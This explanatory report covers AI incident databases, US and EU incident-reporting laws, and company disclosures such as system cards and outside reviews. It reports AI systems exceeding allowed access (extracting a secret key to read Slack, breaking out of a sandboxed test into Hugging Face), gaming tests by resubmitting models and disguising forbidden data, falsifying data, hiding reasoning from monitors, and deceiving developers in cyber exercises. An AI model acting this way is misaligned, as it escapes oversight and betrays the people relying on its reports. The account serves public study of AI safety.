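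Wei and Heim compare the AI Incident Database with the US record of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Most of the AI database's top contributors come from civil society. It would be much more useful to engineers if companies contributed too, but they have legal and commercial reasons not to, as McGregor describes.

### Other public databases

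The closest equivalent is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), an independent collection that began in 2019. Its editors work in six stages: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. At the assessment stage they consider relevance, impact, credibility and volume, according to Dixon and Frase. If volume means the amount of coverage, this criterion favours events that have already received attention. The repository also includes controversies, such as public disputes over systems that have not been shown to hurt anyone.

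The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news from around the world, identify relevant articles and group them into events. It covers much more news than a few volunteers could, but it makes mistakes that a careful human editor would catch. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own, and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity of harm.

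| Database | Source | Inclusion rule | Size | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted press reports | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 547 incidents in September 2023; at least 902 by 2026 | Events without coverage; reliance on one main contributor |
| AIAAIC | Press reports found by editors or submitted by the public | Incidents and controversies about AI, algorithms or automation | More than 1,100 entries in July 2023 | Mixes harms with disputes; leaves out some topics, including artificial general intelligence |
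| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Actual harms and potential ones, under separate labels | Thousands of entries | Events without coverage; errors in automatic sorting |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Same as its source | Depends on its source | Everything its source misses, plus labelling errors |

Agreement between these databases is only weak evidence that an event happened. MIT's tracker will always match the AI Incident Database on which events happened, and the other two draw on much of the same press coverage. Researchers also cannot simply combine the collections. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC classify harm in conflicting ways and record different facts about each event.

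### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the system. The databases can't provide this rate because they contain an unknown fraction of the failures and don't record how often people use each system. That fraction also changes as journalists become more interested in AI. For example, if a company improved its chatbot while the chatbot became more popular, the number of reported failures could rise even as the failure rate fell.

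| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Failures per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Total failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 2% | 4% |
| Database entries | 20 | 60 |

The number of entries triples, although the chatbot fails half as often per use and total failures rise by only 50 percent. Dixon and Frase begin their case with the rapid growth of the AI Incident Database since 2010, which they read as a sign that incidents are becoming more frequent. That is probably true, given how much more people use AI, but the database cannot show how much more frequent incidents have become, or whether any particular kind of system is becoming less safe.

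Comparing companies is also difficult, because a famous chatbot's mistake can make the news within hours, while an error in a benefits office's software may affect thousands of people before any journalist hears of it.

Hospitals illustrate how much the number of recorded incidents depends on the reporting system. Dixon and Frase cite an analysis of New York, where hospitals had to report certain adverse events to the state. The state's system recorded 11,028 between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary scheme run by a hospital accreditation body received 176 reports from New York, about one for every 63 in the state's system. Some of the gap must come from definitions, because the voluntary scheme was for events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The federal agency that runs another voluntary database warns users not to use it to calculate how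 often incidents occur. Only 103 providers had registered with that database, in a country with 6,129 hospitals.

Dixon and Frase also cite car crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved such systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report crashes, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. Dixon and Frase think the order explains much of the increase. That is plausible, but the comparison is poor because the earlier figure counts investigations, while the later one counts reports, covers a wider range of automated systems and comes from a time when more cars had them.

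The databases are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. A developer planning a mental health chatbot can look up the harms that journalists have linked to earlier chatbots and test for them. Even a single well-documented incident is useful for this.

### How to design a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have systems beyond independent databases. From these cases Wei and Heim derive seven choices that the designer of an AI system has to make. Applied to NASA's scheme and to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, they look like this:

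| Design choice | NASA's aviation scheme | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability and warning officials |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and some security breaches |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses | Almost only serious harm |
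| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Officials know the company, but the report is exempt from public records requests |
| What happens next | NASA gives feedback on hazards | Officials review reports and publish a yearly summary |

The design of an incident reporting system depends largely on its goal. A system meant for learning needs people to volunteer embarrassing facts, which they won't do if the recipient can fine them, while one meant for accountability has to identify whoever was responsible. Wei and Heim find that systems which try to do both are rare, and suggest that governments may need more than one. They also mention that if every report goes to a regulator, the regulator may not want to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad.

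Deciding which incidents should be reported is also difficult. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Much can be learned from near misses, but a system that collects all of them, along with every complaint about a chatbot's tone, could overwhelm the people who read the reports. If the definition is vague, companies will exploit it. When the road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later issued a voluntary recall for the same defects the regulator had identified.

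Information about AI failures is also likely to be scattered. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where the information is split among farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and government departments. Similarly, a bank may see fraud committed with AI, and a doctor may see psychological harm linked to it, without the developer seeing either. Not every developer gives users a way to report harm, and the existing forms don't always include a question about what happened.

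Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid of three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Companies and professionals could voluntarily report other events. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could file citizen reports. Mandatory reporting gets information from companies that would rather stay silent, but only on events that legislators anticipated. Voluntary reports can cover near misses and new kinds of failure, while citizen reports can reveal harms that the company has missed or ignored. Dixon and Frase also want every channel to record the same basic facts, an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and software to collect technical data automatically.

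Wei and Heim cite New York's hospitals as evidence that mandatory reports improve safety. The state used its data on operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body to write new protocols in 2001. Such events then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, chance could easily explain the fall. The argument for using several reporting channels is more convincing, because each channel reaches people whom the others miss. Common standards would help too. In cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other.

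McGregor recommends a more modest start, in which governments first collect only AI security incidents. Governments already coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept this, whereas a public record of harms could increase their liability. He sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that would define kinds of incident and move towards federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps. Beginning with security may well be the easiest plan to pass, but it could miss harms that involve no security breach, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Security staff are also more used to secrecy, often with good reason, because publishing a vulnerability can help attackers, whereas publishing a safety hazard mostly helps other people avoid it.

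### What the law requires

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same date, although some duties begin a year later.

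| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
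| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the country where it happened | No routine publication of reports | Set by member states |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
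| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public safety authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable public safety authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028; redacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

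California and New York define "critical safety incident" narrowly, excluding most of what people would call an AI incident. They list four kinds. The first is theft of a frontier model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as through a cyberattack by a model without human oversight. The fourth, the only one that requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

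Under these definitions, if someone stole a complete working copy of a frontier model, the company would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications would probably not qualify either. Legislators may have wanted to spare officials from many trivial reports, but their definitions also exclude nearly all near misses.

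Illinois' law appears to take the same approach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely following the other two.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. Wei and Heim still find it somewhat ambiguous. The EU's rules have a different gap, because Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market. The Next Web notes that the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. California's law does cover internal models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

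The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for some of these systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. There will therefore be few reports under Article 73 before those dates.

The deadlines are less strict than they look, because they don't start until the company notices the problem. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the law doesn't address slow detection, which the police complained about in the case of the false tip. New York's 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same standard, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That standard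 makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off a formal conclusion.

The fines are small for the companies that face them. In California and New York, they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these provisions set no fine for them. Reporting a failure may cost even a large developer more in lawsuits and lost customers than the fine would.

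None of the states sends reports to a body as neutral as NASA. California comes closest, because its reports go to an emergency office and only the attorney general can sue. However, the office may pass reports to other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, and in Illinois the attorney general receives them directly.

The differences between the states may matter less in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate everywhere. A company can meet most of the deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. California and New York also let their agencies accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on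 Frontier AI* describes a similar provision in Illinois.

As of October 2026, the public has not seen an official summary of these reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports to be submitted to legislators, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary and shows none filed. That summary may contain very little, because officials must anonymise and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials might receive only one or two reports a year, since there are few frontier developers and the reporting threshold is very high, and almost any useful detail could then identify the company.

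### Audits and whistleblowers

A duty to report works only if the company notices an incident and admits to it. Illinois has added a check that depends on neither. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins describes as the first such requirement in the United States. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Skadden adds that the developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years.

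California and New York require much less. Large developers there must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, and may report that none were involved.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, including whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. This is useful because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a developer keeps its promises. But a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, so a clean audit does not show that a model is safe. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who has an interest in being hired again the next year.

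Employees can reveal problems that auditors never see. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

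The most valuable protection may be the rule on what each side must prove. An employee dismissed after giving a warning must show that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

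These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The AI law also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so an employee who thinks officials are too slow takes a much greater risk by going to the press, the only recipient listed here that would make the information public.

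New York's act contains no section on whistleblowers. Illinois's law protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor's party. Davis Wright Tremaine says those duties start in January 2027. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year from January 2027.

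### Will companies file anything useful?

Critics of mandatory reporting expect lawyers to write the reports and include as little information as the law allows. A worse effect could be that companies keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite work by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods on firms that do this deliberately because they fear an opponent will use the records in court. If AI companies did the same, even their own engineers would know less about failures.

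California's requirements allow a minimal report. The form has to include the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. It doesn't have to include the cause or what the company changed afterwards. The law exempts the report from public records requests but doesn't prevent its use in a lawsuit. A developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

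There is some evidence that mandatory reporting does good even when companies dislike it. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to tell the attorney general about data breaches. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim suggest that the laws worked by deterring unsafe practices, in which case their benefit would have depended little on the quality of the reports.

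The critics are largely right about learning, though, which is a separate benefit from deterrence. An engineer at another company can learn little from two cautious sentences written by a legal department, even if officials pass them on. Legal protection could make people more forthcoming. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. But physicians might not act as they said, and protection may also deprive injured people of evidence they need for compensation.

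The first report of an incident does not need to be informative if somebody can follow it up. Wei and Heim suggest a short notice soon after discovery, with details and the results of an investigation later. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report. Officials can still learn from a defensive notice that something happened, and when. To find the cause, they need the power to obtain logs and question staff, which SB 53 does not give to California's Office of Emergency Services. The US National Transportation Safety Board has that power, and US law excludes its conclusions from damages suits while leaving the underlying facts available to both sides. A similar arrangement for AI would answer most of the objection that fear of lawsuits makes companies report defensively, without taking away the victims' evidence.

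## What do AI companies publish about their own systems?

Frontier developers publish far more about their systems on their own websites than they report to regulators, and they decide most of what those publications include.

System cards are the best-known documents that AI companies publish about their own systems. Companies also publish research papers, blog posts and accounts of people misusing their models, such as the Anthropic findings that WDBO broadcast. Risk reports are a newer format, in which a company argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its systems are. Anthropic has published risk reports on sabotage by its own models and on the automation of AI research.

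The documents often build on each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying tendencies. A reader who doubts this has to check the evidence on Fable 5.

### One system card, claim by claim

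OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. The card is as long as a short book and mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Outsiders can check some of these comparisons, but others depend on data that only OpenAI has.

| OpenAI's claim or an outside finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
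| Better health answers: 64.7 points, against 60.5 for Sol | HealthBench Professional, a public test, with a published scoring rule | Anyone who can use both models |
| Fewer serious oversteps in coding: 34 flags, against 73 for Sol | 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI |
| Better resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages: attackers succeed in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems | Gray Swan, working with OpenAI |
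| Malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 simulated cyber exercises | A new test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | The institute |
| Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task | A test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Apollo, over three days |

The health score is the easiest to check. Long answers tend to score higher on this test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before a deduction of about 3.5 points, which gives the published 64.7. On 22 September OpenAI replaced Astra's health scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. Outsiders could in principle have caught this error by running the public tests themselves.

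Nobody outside OpenAI could catch a similar mistake in the coding comparison. OpenAI took conversations in which its staff had given tasks to Codex, its coding agent, and removed the final turn from each. Astra and Sol then each produced a new final turn, while another language model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring model rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4, with level 3 meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

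The difference between 34 and 73 flags is too large to put down to chance, but some of it could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI does ask readers to weigh the results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

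Astra also seemed to realise more often that it was being tested, in 9.6% of these tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained the result by leaving out every task in which either model wrote about being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a good check, but it misses cases where a model suspected a test and didn't write that down.

OpenAI also used real user conversations in its tests of harmful requests and factual errors. It has good reasons to keep this data private, because users would rightly object to having their conversations published and later models may train on test questions that are public. But readers then have to trust how OpenAI selected the conversations and graded the results.

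The outside testers were more cautious about Astra than OpenAI was. The UK institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects that were not part of the exercise and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell to what extent Astra behaved this way because it suspected the exercises were simulated. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

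Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given how often it showed awareness of being tested and how little time Apollo had.

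OpenAI deserves credit for printing these findings in its own card, but they are easy to miss. The card opens with seven points, which OpenAI also published separately as a *Safety overview* (2026), and neither the institute's simulated attacks nor Apollo's warning is among them. The seven points do include an unflattering one, that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, along with the claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

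A system card can also change after journalists and customers have read it. By 29 September OpenAI had listed six sets of changes to this one. On 9 September, six days after publication, it expanded the section on alignment to caution that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### A published success

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of the work of alignment researchers. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models.

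| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
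| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

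Three to five public tests measured each failure. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect, its share of the possible improvement is 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method with shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 0.33. Using the geometric mean stopped the agents from doing well by neglecting one test. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

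For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on a test that the agents never saw, as well as on those they had practised on. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

Many of the methods were variations on known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier published work. The agents mainly contributed speed and persistence in trying variations.

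The comparison with human researchers attracts the most attention and is the weakest part of the paper. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

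However, the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about 1 standard deviation above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison of agents and humans.

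The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods and excluded those methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. The monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they might share its blind spots, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

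The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit, because the agents need a test to improve against and cannot work on failures that nobody has learned to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on tasks that people find hard to judge could look convincing and still contain serious errors, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. The ten-failure study does not contradict this argument, because it used public tests to judge success.

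Outsiders can check most of this study. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, the small models are openly available, and a single training run needs little computing power. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment closest to Anthropic's own products without an early version of Opus 4.8, for which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

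### A self-reported failure

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a mistake in its training. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, graders (often other language models) score the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. OpenAI's policy is not to show graders the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). If a grader marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, and staff would lose one of their best ways of catching it.

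OpenAI disclosed that some graders had accidentally seen its models' chain of thought. *AI News*, a post on the community site Skool, dates the disclosure to 7 May and lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models in the GPT-5.1 to 5.4 range. OpenAI asked the outside organisations Redwood Research, Apollo and METR to review its analysis.

Redwood, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, and found the mistake by building a system that detects such grading and running it on past training. OpenAI argued that the mistake probably did little harm, mainly because the graders gave much the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and because the models' scores on its tests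 of how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on those test scores, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. He still worried about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders had marked it down only for those. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would have applied to 15 attempts in a million. (The reviewer wrote 150 in a million, which is an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's tests could easily miss an effect that small on the graders.

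Frontier training is so large that even a very small share of it could change a model. Redwood's reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Fifteen millionths of that is 150 million tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, larger numbers of graded samples did not change various features of a model's reasoning. The reviewer found the experiments convincing for the features tested, but thought that a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster. He put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

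He also distinguished what the evidence showed from what readers had to take on trust. OpenAI's account looked very reasonable to someone willing to assume the best about what it left out, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspected the company of choosing evidence to reassure people. The most important omission was how much computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, which it treats as commercially sensitive.

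The review improved the public record because OpenAI shared a draft in advance. The reviewer could not evaluate several key claims at first, and OpenAI then added answers to his most important questions. Redwood also used the review to advertise, inviting other companies to ask for the same service. But its criticisms were specific, and OpenAI acted on them before most people had read the post.

Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes, at least its second independent incident of this kind. Redwood worried less about the damage to these models than about companies being unable to reliably follow their own training rules. As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic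 drew public criticism for a failure it had reported itself.

The problem of unrevealing reasoning came back with Astra in September. OpenAI found that Astra had much more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than earlier models had, and that this control grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that direct grading of the reasoning was not a significant cause, but it had no full explanation. OpenAI has also published some of its monitoring tests for other researchers and developers to run, although some rely on private or restricted data.

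### How much do companies disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish these cases, so the cases are weak evidence of how much companies disclose in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) systematically compared 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft.

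Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks, news stories and outside analysis did not count. The method follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier project that scored developers on how much they disclose.

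The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% in that area, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. Seven of the eight promises did not commit companies to publish anything, and a company that wrote more about the same practices would have scored higher. The scores therefore measure disclosure much better than safety. They are also out of date, because the evidence stops before California passed its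 disclosure law and OpenAI or Anthropic published any of the documents described above.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make more specific promises and report publicly on them six months later. Such reports would have cleared up many of the zero scores, since the public would at least know whether a company claimed to have kept its promises.

Interviews with people who test AI systems can also reveal what companies leave unpublished. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety tests between November 2025 and January 2026. Those working in industry based consequential decisions on internal evaluations rather than published tests. These evaluations used user feedback, logs of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. One interviewee thought companies often developed and publicised safety tests as part of a "PR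 campaign". Another had presented a test at a conference and put it online, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it.

Five people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot represent an industry, and these five worked mostly on subjects such as bias and mental health rather than cyberattacks or loss of control. Still, their account fits the Astra card, in which OpenAI combined public tests with tests drawn from its users' conversations and employees' coding tasks. Companies also have a clear reason to prefer internal data, which is closer to how people use their products.

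If the interviewees are typical, companies do not rely most on the public tests that researchers can check most easily. A company that keeps its internal tests private could still let an outside group inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Outside assessment by agreement

METR has gone furthest with this approach. In May 2026 it published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, on the risk that AI agents inside a company would deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says that METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their abilities, alignment and control measures. This access included internal models and their chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's announcements.

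METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR made public. Confidential access would be hard to get without a condition like this, because the evidence includes security measures and commercial secrets. But the condition also means readers cannot tell whether a company held back a detail to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

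METR has also dealt with this problem in its reviews of individual companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists several, including a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. In an updated version of that review, METR says it saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence readers cannot see, which helps them judge how much they are taking on trust.

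METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts model access and tokens from companies that can refuse both next time, so it has some reason to be lenient, as a paid auditor does. Against that, METR works with several companies, and its reputation depends on its independence. Its agreements also gave it far more to examine than Apollo could see in three days.

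## How were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 made public?

METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on access that four companies had agreed to in advance. A serious incident leaves much less time to negotiate, as METR found in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead they began to communicate with each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test.

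### From the attack to the two reports

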